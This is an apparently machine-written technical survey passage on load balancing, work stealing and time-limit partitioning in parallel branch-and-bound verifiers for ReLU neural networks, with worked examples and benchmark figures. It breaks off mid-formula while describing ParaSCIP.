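# Load balancing and work stealing in parallel branch-and-bound for neural network verification

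## How branch-and-bound verifies a network, and where parallel work comes from

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network behaves as required on every input in a given set, whereas testing covers only the inputs someone tries. The set might contain every image that differs slightly from one photograph, or every position and speed at which another aircraft could approach. A complete verifier always reaches a yes or a no, given enough time. Many complete verifiers use branch-and-bound, an exact optimisation method that dates from 1960. They split the question into subproblems, try to settle each one with a quick estimate, and split again wherever the estimate is too coarse. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) recast the leading verifiers of its day as special cases of this method.

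The subproblems form a tree, and a hard verification question can produce hundreds of thousands of them. Several processors can share the tree. Load balancing means spreading the work so that no processor is idle for long. One way to do this is work stealing, in which a processor that runs out of subproblems takes some from another. Both techniques developed in other kinds of tree search, such as scheduling and integer programming, and much of the evidence about them still comes from those fields.

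### The verification problem

A feed-forward network computes its output layer by layer. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's values by a matrix of weights, adds constants, and passes each result z through an activation function. In a ReLU (rectified linear unit) network, that function is max(0, z). A neuron is active when z is positive and outputs z unchanged; otherwise it is inactive and outputs zero. In either state the neuron is a linear function, which is easy to reason about, but the state depends on the network's input.

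A query adds an input region C, usually a box that gives each input a lower and an upper limit, and a property that the outputs must satisfy. Verifiers turn the property into a margin m(x), a single number that is positive exactly when the output for x is acceptable. For an image classifier the margin can be the score of the correct label minus the score of a rival label. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, show that any "and/or" combination of linear inequalities on the outputs fits this form, because extra layers can take the minimum of several margins for "and" and the maximum for "or". The question is then whether

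min { m(x) : x in C } > 0.

This problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Verifiers therefore start with a relaxation, which replaces each ReLU with constraints that allow all of its possible input-output pairs and some impossible ones. They then compute a lower bound L on the margin under those constraints. L never exceeds the true minimum, so a positive L proves the property. A negative L is inconclusive, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) explain in *Beta-CROWN*, because the network may violate the property or the low value may come from a combination of neuron values that no input produces.

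Suppose the verifier knows that z lies between l and u over the whole region. If l is at least zero, the neuron is always active, and if u is at most zero, it is always inactive. In both cases a linear function replaces it exactly. Only unstable neurons, with l below zero and u above it, need a relaxation and so add looseness. When a bound fails, the verifier splits the problem by shrinking the region or by fixing the state of an unstable neuron. Either split lets the relaxation admit fewer impossible values.

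### The sequential loop

The frontier is the set of subproblems that the verifier has created but not yet closed or split. At the start, it contains only the original query.

```
frontier ← { original query }
while frontier is not empty:
    S ← take a subproblem from frontier
    L ← lower bound on the margin over S
    if L > 0: continue                      (S is closed)
    x ← a trial input
    if m(x) ≤ 0: return "violated", x       (counterexample)
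    split S into S1 and S2; add both to frontier
return "verified"
```

Computing the bound usually also produces a good trial input without extra work. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2021) describes a verifier that runs the real network on the input at which the relaxed problem reaches its minimum.

In ordinary optimisation, branch-and-bound also keeps an incumbent, the best solution found so far, and discards any subproblem that cannot improve on it. Bunel and colleagues obtain the yes/no version by setting the incumbent to zero at the start. Whether a subproblem can be closed then depends only on its own bound, which makes it easier to process subproblems in parallel.

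Their running example has two inputs, x1 and x2, each ranging from −2 to 2, so their sum s = x1 + x2 ranges from −4 to 4. The first ReLU computes a = max(0, s), the second computes b = max(0, −s), and the output is y = −a − b. The property is y > −5, so the margin is y + 5 = 5 − a − b. Since a + b is the absolute value of s, which is at most 4, the true minimum of the margin is 1 and the property holds.

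With interval arithmetic as the bounding step, the verifier computes a range for each quantity in the network. At the root, a and b both range from 0 to 4, so the lower bound is 5 − 4 − 4 = −3. This bound combines a = 4 with b = 4, which cannot occur together because the first needs s = 4 and the second needs s = −4. The trial input (0, 0) has margin 5, so it is not a counterexample. The root is still undecided, and the loop splits on the first ReLU.

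| Subproblem | Range of a | Range of b | Lower bound on margin | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original query | 0 to 4 | 0 to 4 | −3 | split |
| First ReLU active (s ≥ 0) | 0 to 4 | 0 | 1 | closed |
| First ReLU inactive (s ≤ 0) | 0 | 0 to 4 | 1 | closed |

The frontier is now empty and the verifier returns "verified" after three bounding calls.

In the middle row, b equals zero only because the bounding method used the constraint s ≥ 0, which came from splitting one neuron, when it bounded the other. An interval pass that started again from the ranges of x1 and x2 would put b between 0 and 4 and return −3. Fast bound-propagation methods in practical verifiers could not use such split constraints either, so Wang and colleagues designed β-CROWN to use them.

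If the property is instead y > −3, which is false, the margin is 3 − a − b and the root bound is −5. After the same split, the active subproblem has a lower bound of −1 and stays open. This bound corresponds to s = 4, so the verifier tries the input (2, 2), finds a margin of −1 and stops. The inactive subproblem is still on the frontier, but the verifier does not need to process it.

A tighter relaxation can make branching unnecessary. Linear-programming verifiers usually use the triangle relaxation, which bounds a ReLU from below by 0 and by z, and from above by the straight line joining its values at l and u. In the original example this gives a ≤ (s + 4)/2 and b ≤ (4 − s)/2. These upper bounds sum to 4 for every s, so the margin is at least 1 at the root and no split is needed. Tighter bounds generally take more computation per subproblem but leave fewer subproblems to process.

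Branch-and-bound with ReLU splits must end. Once every unstable neuron has a fixed state, the network is linear over the subproblem, and a method that enforces the split constraints then computes the exact minimum. But n unstable neurons allow up to 2ⁿ combinations of states, so the worst case is exponential.

### Two kinds of split, two ways to bound

An input split halves the range of one input, while a ReLU split fixes one neuron as active or inactive. In the toy network, halving the range of x1 gives two subproblems with a lower bound of −1 each, so the verifier must also halve x2 in both before all four quarters close with a lower bound of 1. This takes seven bounding calls instead of the ReLU split's three, but plain interval arithmetic is enough for all seven. Input splits tighten the bounds of every layer and never create a subproblem that contains no input, whereas a ReLU split can.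 They work well on networks with few inputs, such as the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance controllers for unmanned aircraft. Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues (2020), in *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks*, explain that input splits scale badly to perception networks, which often have hundreds or thousands of inputs, because narrowing one input settles the state of few neurons. For such networks, Ferrari, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound*, split on ReLUs only.

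Bounding methods fall into two families. The first uses a linear-programming solver, normally on a CPU, to minimise the margin over the relaxed network, subject to the triangle constraints, the input limits and the splits made so far. The second, bound propagation, starts from the margin and works backwards through the layers. At each layer it substitutes a linear lower or upper limit for every unstable ReLU, until the margin has a lower bound that is a linear function of the inputs alone. A linear function is easy to minimise over a box, since each input goes to one end of its range. CROWN is the standard method of this kind, and β-CROWN extends it with one adjustable multiplier for each split neuron. Any non-negative multipliers give a valid bound, so the verifier can improve them for a few gradient steps and stop at any point. Bound propagation consists mostly of matrix products, which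 suit a GPU.

The choice of family affects how many subproblems need to be distributed. Wang and colleagues compare verifiers on 100 robustness queries for a small image classifier, with a limit of one hour per query. BaBSR, which uses a linear-programming solver, averaged about 1,020 branches and 2,368 seconds per query and timed out on 36% of them. β-CROWN with the same rule for choosing splits averaged about 510,000 branches and 226 seconds per query and timed out on 6%. The BaBSR figures come from its own authors, so the times are not a controlled comparison, but a 500-fold difference in the number of branches is too large for hardware to explain. A scheme that distributes a thousand slow subproblems well may therefore not work well for half a million fast ones.

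### Three places where work can run in parallel

Separate queries are the easiest source of parallel work. In a robustness study, researchers may check the same property on hundreds of images. These queries are independent, so each can run in its own process. This completes more queries per hour but doesn't make a single long query finish sooner.

Parallel work also exists inside one bounding call. A matrix product already occupies many GPU cores, and De Palma and colleagues point out that the upper and lower bounds of all neurons in a layer are separate problems that a GPU can solve together. One call can also run across several GPUs. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) divide a network's weight matrices between two GPUs to fit larger networks into memory. On a network with one very wide layer,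 this cuts peak memory per GPU from 26,826 to 13,513 megabytes. For complete verification, each GPU gathers a layer's full weights just before using them and then runs the usual branch-and-bound iteration, so the tree gets no shorter.

Load balancing and work stealing apply to the level between these two, the subproblems of a single query. Once a subproblem is on the frontier, bounding it requires only the network, the input region and its own list of splits. Two workers can therefore bound two subproblems independently, or one GPU can bound a whole batch in a single pass.

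Operations researchers classify the sources of parallel work slightly differently. Gmys (2020), in *Solving large permutation flow-shop scheduling problems on GPU-accelerated supercomputers*, follows a 1994 survey in separating the exploration of disjoint parts of the tree from the simultaneous bounding of sibling subproblems, and treats parallelism within the bounding function as a third model. The first two both work at the level of subproblems. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Para-B&B*, a paper on a general solver for mixed-integer programs, list one more option. It duplicates the tree instead of dividing it, running several differently guided searches of the same problem side by side and letting them share what they find.

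### Measuring the gain

A worker is anything that processes subproblems, such as a thread, a process, a GPU or a whole machine. The makespan is the wall-clock time from the start until the last worker finishes. If one worker needs time T₁ and p workers need Tₚ, the speedup is T₁/Tₚ and the efficiency is the speedup divided by p. At 100% efficiency, eight workers finish in an eighth of the time one worker needs.

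An example from Wu and colleagues shows why the makespan depends on balance as well as total work. Splitting on one ReLU produces subproblems that take 10 and 300 seconds, while splitting on another produces subproblems that take 150 and 160 seconds. The total is 310 seconds either way. With two workers, the first split has a makespan of 300 seconds (speedup 1.03, efficiency 52%) and the second has a makespan of 160 seconds (speedup 1.94, efficiency 97%). Real trees are often closer to the first case.

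Published efficiencies vary widely. Zhang and colleagues report a mean speedup of 2.17 with eight threads on 80 benchmark problems (27% efficiency), and a best case of 5.12 (64%). Their threads were idle for 34.7% of the time on average. That much idle time alone would still allow a speedup of about five, so much of the loss must have another cause, such as synchronisation or work that a single thread would have avoided. Gmys reports about 90% efficiency on 128 GPUs for a scheduling problem that takes one GPU 27 hours, which reduces the running time to roughly a quarter of an hour. Neither result concerns neural networks, and the scheduling problem has an unusually large supply of very small subproblems.

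Speedup can also be misleading. Suppose a property is false and the only counterexample turns up at the end of the 10-second subproblem in the example above. A single worker that happens to start with the other subproblem needs 310 seconds, while two workers stop after 10, an apparent speedup of 31. That speedup comes from luck in the search order and is a poor measure of how well the work was spread. Properties that hold are a better test because the workers must close every subproblem. The baseline must also use comparable settings. In early runs, Vorobyov and Ilyushin saw a 27-fold advantage for their two-GPU version, then found that the single-GPU version was using different batch and pruning settings and so processing a different workload. They added a switch that forces both versions to bound the same number of subproblems per round.

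## How uneven the subproblem trees are

Each split divides a subproblem in two but often leaves most of the remaining work on one side. One child may close after a single bounding call while its sibling grows into hundreds of nodes, and there is usually no way to tell which is which without solving them. The difference depends on which neuron or input the verifier splits, the network's weights, and how tight the bounds are.

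### Why one child is harder than the other

Splitting an unstable neuron whose input z lies between −1 and 9 produces one child that is much easier than the parent and another that is nearly the same as the parent. If the verifier fixes the neuron as inactive, z must lie between −1 and 0 and the output is exactly zero. The neurons it feeds then have narrower ranges, and some may become stable without further splits. If the verifier fixes it as active, z lies between 0 and 9, which is nine-tenths of the old interval, and the output can still be anything from 0 to 9. The active child is easier only because the relaxation of this one neuron becomes exact, and that relaxation was already fairly tight. With bounds l and u, the upper line of the triangle relaxation lies at most −l·u/(u − l) above the true ReLU. That gap is 0.9 for the interval from −1 to 9, but 2.5 for an interval of the same width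 centred on zero.

Wu and colleagues, who work on the open-source verifier Marabou, measure this lopsidedness with a number they call polarity. For an unstable neuron with input bounds l and u,

polarity = (l + u) / (u − l).

Polarity ranges from −1 to 1 and equals 0 when the interval is centred on zero. The neuron above has a polarity of 0.8. Amir, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks*, extend the measure to neurons that output only the sign of their input. In their example, a neuron with bounds −10 and 10 has polarity 0, and splitting it gives two roughly balanced subproblems. With bounds −10 and 1 the polarity is −0.82, and the child with the small positive range may be much easier to solve than the other.

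Polarity takes almost no computation because the verifier already has both bounds, but it is only a rough guide. The bounds can be loose, so z may never come near one end of its interval, and the width of a range does not show how many inputs fall inside it.

The neuron's position also matters. More neurons depend on a neuron in an early layer, so fixing it tends to tighten more bounds. Marabou considers both position and polarity when it chooses a ReLU. From the first 5% of unfixed neurons, in layer order, it picks the one with polarity closest to zero. In an ACAS Xu network, which has 300 ReLUs, that leaves at most 15 candidates. The rule is meant to produce even splits, like the 150- and 160-second split in the earlier illustration, whose times Wu and colleagues made up to explain the idea.

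Unevenness matters more when a split leaves a child about as hard as its parent. Wu and colleagues found that for many possible splits, one child or even both took about as long as the original problem, or longer. Their benchmark results show how much such splits can hurt performance. They ran 300 robustness queries on networks that classify handwritten digits, with a limit of one hour per query. Marabou proved 140 properties on a single core with no partition. On eight cores, it proved only 78 when the problem was partitioned by halving input ranges, but 181 with ReLU splits. These networks have 784 inputs, so after input splits each worker starts on a subproblem that is nearly the same as the original. Part of the loss probably also comes from attempts that the parallel version abandons at a time limit before it splits the subproblem again.

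Marabou can also remove some lopsided neurons before the search begins. For each unstable neuron, it assumes the state with the smaller range and gives the solver two seconds to show that no counterexample exists there. If the solver succeeds, any counterexample must have the neuron in the other state, so Marabou fixes it there and never has to split it. The measured gain was small over 680 queries, with proved properties rising from 458 to 463 and counterexamples found falling from 101 to 99. Longer limits fixed more neurons, but beyond eight seconds per neuron the gain was no longer worth the extra preprocessing time.

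The evidence for polarity itself is indirect. Amir and colleagues ran 500 robustness queries on a binarized digit classifier, with eight cores and a limit of 5,000 seconds. Marabou solved 458 of them with polarity-based splits and 218 when it halved input ranges instead. But this comparison changes both the kind of split and the rule for choosing it, and the network again has 784 inputs, a size at which input splits do badly anyway. A test of polarity alone would compare it with another way of choosing which neuron to split.

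### Measured depths and sizes

The most detailed published figures on tree shape are from 2019 and 2020 and concern the ACAS Xu benchmark. They describe the verifiers of that time and may not hold for current ones, since a tighter or faster bounding method produces a different tree. The benchmark has 45 networks with five inputs each and ten properties, some of which apply to only one network.

*Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices* (Rubies-Royo, Calandra and colleagues, 2019) recorded the depth at which each branch ended. Its verifier bounds subproblems with linear programs and halves one input range at a time. It chooses the input by estimating how much each possible split would tighten the bounds inside the network.

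Their node counts make it possible to judge balance as well as depth. A binary tree with n nodes has (n + 1)/2 leaves, and the mean depth of its leaves is at least log₂((n + 1)/2), which a perfectly balanced tree reaches. The last column of the table gives this minimum for properties with a single tree.

| Property | Networks | Outcome | Branch depth (mean ± standard deviation) | Minimum mean depth for that many nodes |
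|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | holds | 6.79 ± 1.90 | – |
| 2 | 30 | violated | 14.29 ± 7.94 | – |
| 3 | 42 | holds | 2.03 ± 1.49 | – |
| 4 | 42 | holds | 0.85 ± 1.03 | – |
| 5 | 1 | holds | 9.25 ± 2.79 | 7.5 |
| 6 | 1 | holds | 10.1 ± 2.48 | – |
| 8 | 1 | violated | 18.33 ± 10.05 | 6.9 |
| 9 | 1 | holds | 9.09 ± 1.47 | 8.5 |
| 10 | 1 | holds | 5.34 ± 0.89 | 5.0 |

Property 7 is missing because the verifier did not finish it in three hours. The row for property 2 leaves out networks on which either this splitting rule or the older one ran out of time. When Rubies-Royo and colleagues include those networks, the mean depth rises to 21.02.

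For properties 9 and 10, the measured depth is within 0.6 levels of the minimum, so these trees are close to balanced. Property 5 is more uneven, at 1.7 levels above the minimum. Property 8 is far more uneven than these three. With the older gradient-based splitting rule, its tree was almost a chain, the most lopsided tree possible, in which every split produces one leaf and one child that splits again. The tree had only 95 nodes but a mean depth of 24.1, compared with 24.5 for a chain of the same size.

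Properties 2 and 8 are false, though. The verifier searches depth-first and stops at the first counterexample, so a long, thin tree may be a single path whose siblings the verifier never explored. The trees it finished, for properties that hold, are much less lopsided.

*Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* (Bak, Tran and colleagues, 2020) counts paths instead of nodes. Its method carries the whole input set through the network one neuron at a time and splits the set whenever a neuron's input can be either positive or negative. Each combination of signs that some input can produce is one path. The paper reports 338,600 paths for property 9. The tree of Rubies-Royo and colleagues for the same property and network has 737 nodes and therefore 369 leaves, about 900 times fewer. The main reason is that path enumeration follows every path to the output layer,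 even when the outputs are nowhere near a violation, while branch-and-bound closes a whole region as soon as its bound is positive. Property 7 covers the entire input space, and the enumeration went through hundreds of millions of paths before it found a violation. These counts are far below the 2³⁰⁰ sign combinations possible in principle with 300 neurons.

The same experiments show how hard it is to predict the amount of work from the query. All 45 networks have the same architecture, and property 1 holds for every one of them, yet the enumeration needed between 10 and 408 seconds per network on a 12-thread laptop. Neurify, a verifier that computes bounds with symbolic intervals and halves input ranges, needed between 0.1 and 47 seconds. A time measured with one verifier is also a poor forecast for another. The slowest network for the enumeration took Neurify 22 seconds, and the slowest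 for Neurify took the enumeration 131 seconds, less than a third of its maximum.

Two 2025 papers on the order in which a verifier should explore its subproblems give newer figures for image classifiers with ReLU splits, but these describe the size of the trees rather than their shape. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, by Zhang, Fukuda and colleagues, counts the nodes that a standard breadth-first verifier produced on 690 robustness queries. More than half of the trees had between 100 and 1,000 nodes. This distribution leaves out queries that close at the root, because Zhang and colleagues adjusted the size of the perturbation for each image to obtain trees with more than one node. The standard verifier also solved only 276 of the 690 queries within its limit of 1,000 seconds, so many of the other trees were probably still growing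 when time ran out.

Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification*, likewise selected 552 queries that were neither too easy nor too hard, and their standard verifier solved 230 of them. A worked example in their paper shows why the bound at a node is a weak guide to the work below it. The root's two children have nearly equal bounds, −2.52 and −2.65. One level below them, two subproblems close, a third needs more splits, and the fourth yields a counterexample.

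### Eight subtrees for eight workers

A made-up example shows how imbalance slows a parallel search. Suppose a verifier splits a query into eight subproblems and gives one to each of eight workers. Their subtrees contain 700, 120, 80, 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5 nodes, for a total of 1,000, which excludes the splits that produced the eight subproblems. Each node takes one step to process, and the longest path from the top of any subtree to a leaf has 30 nodes. The property holds, so the workers must process every node.

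With a static partition, each worker keeps the subtree it starts with. The first worker runs out of work after 5 steps. By step 120, seven of the eight are idle, and the last one continues for another 580 steps. The makespan is 700 steps, so the speedup over one worker is 1,000/700, or 1.43, and the efficiency is 18%. An even division of the work would take 125 steps.

Most of the workers in this partition contribute very little. Two workers, one with the largest subtree and the other with the remaining 300 nodes, would also finish in 700 steps, at an efficiency of 71%. Knowing the subtree sizes in advance would not shorten this time as long as the largest subtree cannot be split.

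For properties that hold, the example is near the most uneven split that the ACAS Xu depths support. If the eight subtrees all start three levels below the root, their unequal sizes alone make the mean leaf depth at least 1.4 levels greater than in a balanced tree. Property 5 exceeded its minimum by 1.7 levels, but properties 9 and 10 exceeded theirs by much less. Trees from ReLU splits on image classifiers may well be more skewed, but the published node counts are not enough to tell. Assuming that every node takes the same time is also a simplification, because one linear program can take much longer to solve than another.

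Two limits apply to any way of sharing the tree. Write W for the total work and D for the number of nodes on the longest path, with p workers that each process one node per step. The workers complete at most p nodes per step, so they need at least W/p steps. They also need at least D steps, because a child does not exist until a worker has bounded and split its parent. Therefore

makespan ≥ max(W/p, D).

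For eight workers this gives max(125, 30) = 125 steps. With 34 or more workers, W/p is below 30, so the 30-step longest path becomes the limit and caps the speedup at 33. The worst case is a chain, where about half of the nodes lie on a single path, so the speedup stays below 2 however many workers there are.

The workers can get close to the lower bound if subproblems move between them instantly and no worker is ever idle while a subproblem is waiting. Each step in which all eight workers are busy completes eight nodes, so there are at most 125 such steps. In any other step, the workers process every subproblem on the frontier, which shortens the longest remaining path by one node, so there are at most 30 of those. The makespan is then at most 155 steps. At least 545 of the static partition's 700 steps are therefore avoidable in principle, although moving subproblems takes time in practice.

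### Estimating a subtree before solving it

If a verifier could estimate the size of each subtree cheaply, it could divide the largest ones further before handing them out. The computer scientist Donald Knuth published a method for this in 1975, for backtracking searches in general. A probe starts at the root and picks one child at random, with equal chances, until it reaches a leaf. In a binary tree, a probe that ends at depth d gives the estimate

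1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ᵈ = 2ᵈ⁺¹ − 1,

which is the size of a tree in which every leaf is at depth d. A single estimate can be far off, but the average over all possible probes is exactly right. A probe reaches any particular node at depth k with probability 1/2ᵏ, and when it does, that level adds 2ᵏ to the estimate. Each node therefore contributes exactly 1 on average.

A tree with leaves at depths 1, 2, 3 and 3 has seven nodes, and its probes behave as follows.

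| Where the probe ends | Probability | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Leaf at depth 1 | 1/2 | 3 |
| Leaf at depth 2 | 1/4 | 7 |
| Either leaf at depth 3 | 1/4 | 15 |

The average estimate is 1.5 + 1.75 + 3.75 = 7, which is the tree's true size. But half of all probes give 3, less than half that size.

The error grows quickly with the depth of the tree. A chain of 30 splits has 61 nodes. Fifteen out of sixteen probes end by depth 4 and give an estimate of 31 or less. About one probe in 540 million reaches the bottom and gives an estimate of more than two billion. The expected estimate is still exactly 61, but it depends on deep probes that almost never occur in a sample of practical size. A verifier could finish this tree in 61 bounding calls, while bringing the standard error down to 10% of the true size would take about 350 million probes.

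Knuth's method is therefore least reliable on skewed trees, where a static partition depends most on good estimates. Every probe of a perfectly balanced tree gives the right answer, but such a tree is easy to divide without any estimate. Most probes of a skewed tree end in a short branch and miss the long one, so the method can easily underestimate a subtree that will keep one worker busy long after the others have finished.

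A probe can choose children with unequal probabilities. If it picks a child with probability q, multiplying the weight of everything below by 1/q keeps the average estimate correct. In the seven-node tree, the root's children have subtrees of one and five nodes. If the probe chooses them with probabilities 1/6 and 5/6, and continues to choose in proportion to subtree size further down, every probe gives exactly 7. Setting those probabilities requires knowing the subtree sizes, which the method is meant to estimate. Polarity might provide a rough guess for ReLU splits, but it was proposed for choosing neurons, and a poor guess could make the estimates more erratic.

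Probes also take time, because each new node on the way down needs a bounding call. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues described earlier, the linear-programming verifier BaBSR averaged about 2.3 seconds per branch. At that rate, a hundred separate probes of ten levels each would take nearly 40 minutes, about as long as the average query took. A verifier can save some of this time by reusing bounds computed near the root, where probes overlap. Marabou avoids the need for size estimates by working on each subproblem for a limited time and splitting those it has not finished.

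## Central queues and master-worker designs

Marabou's time-limit scheme, which Wu and colleagues call Split-and-Conquer, uses one queue of subproblems shared by all workers. If a worker doesn't finish a subproblem within its time limit, the subproblem's parts go back on the queue for idle workers to pick up.

Central control is also common in optimisation. According to Zhang and colleagues, the most widely adopted form of parallel branch-and-bound processes several tree nodes at once, usually with a master and its workers. Master-worker designs differ in how much of the work passes through the master, which largely determines how many workers it can serve.

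### A shared queue with time limits

Split-and-Conquer has four settings: the number of initial parts N₀, the initial time limit T₀, the number of parts N created after a timeout, and the factor F by which the time limit then grows.

```
queue ← N₀ parts of the original query, each with limit T₀
each worker repeats:
    (S, t) ← take the next entry from queue
    run the solver on S for at most t seconds
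    if it finds a counterexample: stop everything, return "violated"
    if it runs out of time:
        divide S into N parts
        add each part to queue with limit F × t
when queue is empty and no worker is busy: return "verified"
```

Each solver call runs its own sequential tree search, in which Marabou splits ReLUs as usual. If the call times out, Marabou discards that tree. The new subproblems inherit only the constraints that define them, so their calls start from scratch.

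In their main experiments, Wu and colleagues set N₀ to the number of processors, so every worker has a subproblem from the start. T₀, in seconds, is 10% of the network's size, which comes to 30 seconds for an ACAS Xu network if size means its 300 ReLUs. T₀ limits how long one worker can hold a large subtree while others are idle. N is 4, so a single timeout supplies subproblems for up to four workers.

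Each successive time limit is longer than the last by a factor F of 1.5, which would make the limits for an ACAS Xu network 30, 45, 67.5 and about 101 seconds. Because the limit keeps growing, a call eventually has enough time to finish, so Marabou doesn't keep abandoning hard subproblems. But rebalancing becomes slower deeper in the tree, where one worker may hold a hard subproblem for minutes before sharing any of it.

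A smaller T₀, a smaller F or a larger N makes the verifier split more often. An unlimited T₀ turns the scheme into a static partition. Wu and colleagues chose their values with a grid search on a small subset of their benchmarks, so other solvers and networks may need different ones.

### What abandoned calls cost

The number of timeouts has a simple upper limit. Suppose the property holds, so the run ends only when every call has finished. Let n be the total number of calls and t the number that time out. The initial partition produces N₀ calls and each timeout adds N more, so

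n = N₀ + N·t, and therefore t/n = t/(N₀ + N·t) < 1/N.

With N = 4, fewer than a quarter of all calls time out. Wu and colleagues prove the same bound by counting the nodes of a tree with the original query at its root. They count the root as one more call that timed out, so their theorem requires N to be no larger than N₀, a condition the direct count doesn't need.

This theorem bounds the number of wasted calls but not the time they take. If a call times out after 5 seconds and its four parts then take 1 second each, only one call in five is wasted, but it accounts for 5 of the 9 seconds. As the parts finish faster, the wasted share of the time approaches 100%. A weaker guarantee holds for time. Along any chain of successive timeouts, the time limits form a geometric series, so their sum is less than F/(F − 1) times the last limit, or three times for F = 1.5.

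The eight subtrees from the earlier example, with 700, 120, 80, 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5 nodes, show how much the settings matter. The table uses the same assumptions as that example, with N = 4 and F = 1.5. It leaves out the overhead of partitioning and the few nodes at the top of each partition.

| First limit (steps) | How timeouts divide the work | Calls that time out | Steps wasted | Makespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
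| unlimited | no division | 0 of 8 | 0 | 700 |
| 60 | four equal parts | 7 of 36 | 540 | 238 |
| 130 | four equal parts | 1 of 12 | 130 | 305 |
| 60 | largest subtree sheds only 100 nodes each time | 6 of 32 | 608 | 788 |

With a limit of 60 steps and equal parts, the three largest subtrees time out together and are split into twelve parts, which go on the queue. The quarters of the largest subtree have 175 nodes each, too many for the new limit of 90, so they time out at step 150. Their sixteen parts then occupy all eight workers for two rounds. The makespan is about a third of the static partition's, even though more than a third of the workers' effort is wasted. A first limit of 130 wastes much less, but seven workers wait idle for the largest subtree to time out, and only four have work afterwards.

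The case in the last row is worse than a static partition. The split after each timeout leaves nearly all the nodes in one part, so the largest subtree shrinks only from 700 nodes to 600, 500, 400 and then 300, and the verifier restarts its search each time. Time limits can correct an uneven initial partition only if later splits make the subproblems substantially easier.

### Results on eight cores and in the cloud

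Wu and colleagues also compared one core with eight on two benchmarks besides the digit classifiers described earlier. They used Split-and-Conquer on the eight cores and the same one-hour limit throughout. The table counts solved queries, whether or not the property held. TinyTaxiNet networks estimate an aircraft's position on a taxiway from a camera image of 128 or 2,048 pixels.

| Benchmark | Queries | One core | Eight cores, input splits | Eight cores, ReLU splits |
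|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 180 | 141 | 175 | 170 |
| TinyTaxiNet | 200 | 175 | 144 | 181 |
| Handwritten digits | 300 | 151 | 97 | 203 |
| Total | 680 | 467 | 416 | 554 |

With ReLU splits, eight times the computing power solves 19% more queries. This percentage doesn't measure speedup, because a query that would take a single core twenty hours counts as unsolved even if eight cores cut the time to two and a half hours. Input splits do better only on ACAS Xu, and do worse than a single core on TinyTaxiNet and the digit classifiers. The best configuration, which adds preprocessing and a rule for which side of a split to explore first, solved 574 queries.

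Running times suggest a larger gain on some queries. A single core found counterexamples for 34 TinyTaxiNet queries in a total of 4,591 seconds, and eight cores with ReLU splits also found counterexamples for 34, in 433 seconds. If these are the same 34 queries, the speedup on eight cores is 10.6. Because a search can stop at the first counterexample, luck in the search order may account for much of this speedup.

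The same experiments included Neurify, which also runs in parallel but splits much more eagerly. It solved 533 queries in total, some of them far faster than Marabou, but very few after the first 1,500 seconds. Wu and colleagues suggest that eager splitting solves easy queries quickly but makes the number of subproblems grow too fast on hard ones. The two tools also compute bounds differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of task size.

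To test Split-and-Conquer beyond one machine, Wu and colleagues built gg-Marabou. The gg platform runs a program as a graph of separate tasks, either on local processors or on a cloud service such as AWS Lambda, which starts short computations on demand. Each task runs the solver with a time limit and returns either an answer or a set of new tasks for the parts. They varied the number of Lambda workers from 4 to 1,000 and took the median of three runs per query. T₀ was 5 seconds and F was again 1.5, but N grew with the number of workers p:

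N = 2^⌊(5 + log₂ p)/3⌋.

This gives 4 parts per timeout for 4 workers, 8 for 16 workers and 16 for 1,000. With more workers to supply, each timeout has to produce more work.

The mean running time fell at a nearly constant rate up to just over a hundred workers and leveled off only when runs took a few minutes. At equal numbers of workers, gg-Marabou was about as fast as the ordinary version, so the platform added little overhead. Perfect scaling from 4 to 128 workers would reduce two hours to less than four minutes, which leaves little time for further gains. Sequential timeouts also impose a minimum running time that adding workers cannot reduce, and with these settings five in a row take 66 seconds.

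However, the experiment used only five queries, which Wu and colleagues picked from the hardest ACAS Xu properties that Marabou could prove within two hours on four cores. All five networks suit input splits, so the result may not hold for image classifiers.

*Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) still lists this scheme as one of the tool's two parallel modes. By default, the tool now halves input ranges only when a network has at most ten inputs and otherwise splits on neurons, which fits the results above. In the other mode, a new portfolio mode, each worker runs the whole search with a different random seed. The seeds matter because the solver's newer search procedure makes random choices, and the run ends when the first worker finishes. Marabou 2.0 can also produce a proof certificate that a separate program checks, but not yet in parallel mode.

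### Coordinators that hold little of the tree

Marabou passes all subproblems between workers through the queue, and a timeout discards the search so far. Solvers for mixed-integer programs, which optimise a linear objective when some variables must be whole numbers, avoid both problems by leaving most of the search tree with the workers.

ParaSCIP is a master-worker solver for supercomputers. It uses the Ubiquity Generator (UG) framework, which parallelizes an existing sequential solver, here SCIP. Shinano, Achterberg and colleagues (2020), in *Solving Previously Unsolved MIP Instances with ParaSCIP on Supercomputers*, describe one process, the load coordinator, that assigns all the work. Each of the other processes receives a subproblem and explores the whole subtree below it with its own copy of SCIP. A subproblem is sent as a short list of changed variable bounds, because every worker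 already has the original problem. A neural network verifier could send a list of splits in the same way.

The coordinator keeps only a small reserve of subproblems for workers that run out. When the reserve falls below a target p (10 to 2,000 in the experiments), the coordinator signals selected busy workers to start "collecting". A collecting worker continues its search but regularly sends some of its open subproblems to the coordinator. Once the reserve reaches about 1.5p, the coordinator signals the workers to stop. Unlike a timeout in Split-and-Conquer, this transfer doesn't discard the sender's search. However, it requires a solver that can export its open subproblems, while Split-and-Conquer needs only a solver with a time limit.

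Sending tiny subproblems would waste messages, so ParaSCIP looks for "heavy" ones, which are likely to have large subtrees. A subproblem counts towards the target p if

(its lower bound − lowest bound in the whole tree) / max(|lowest bound in the whole tree|, 1)

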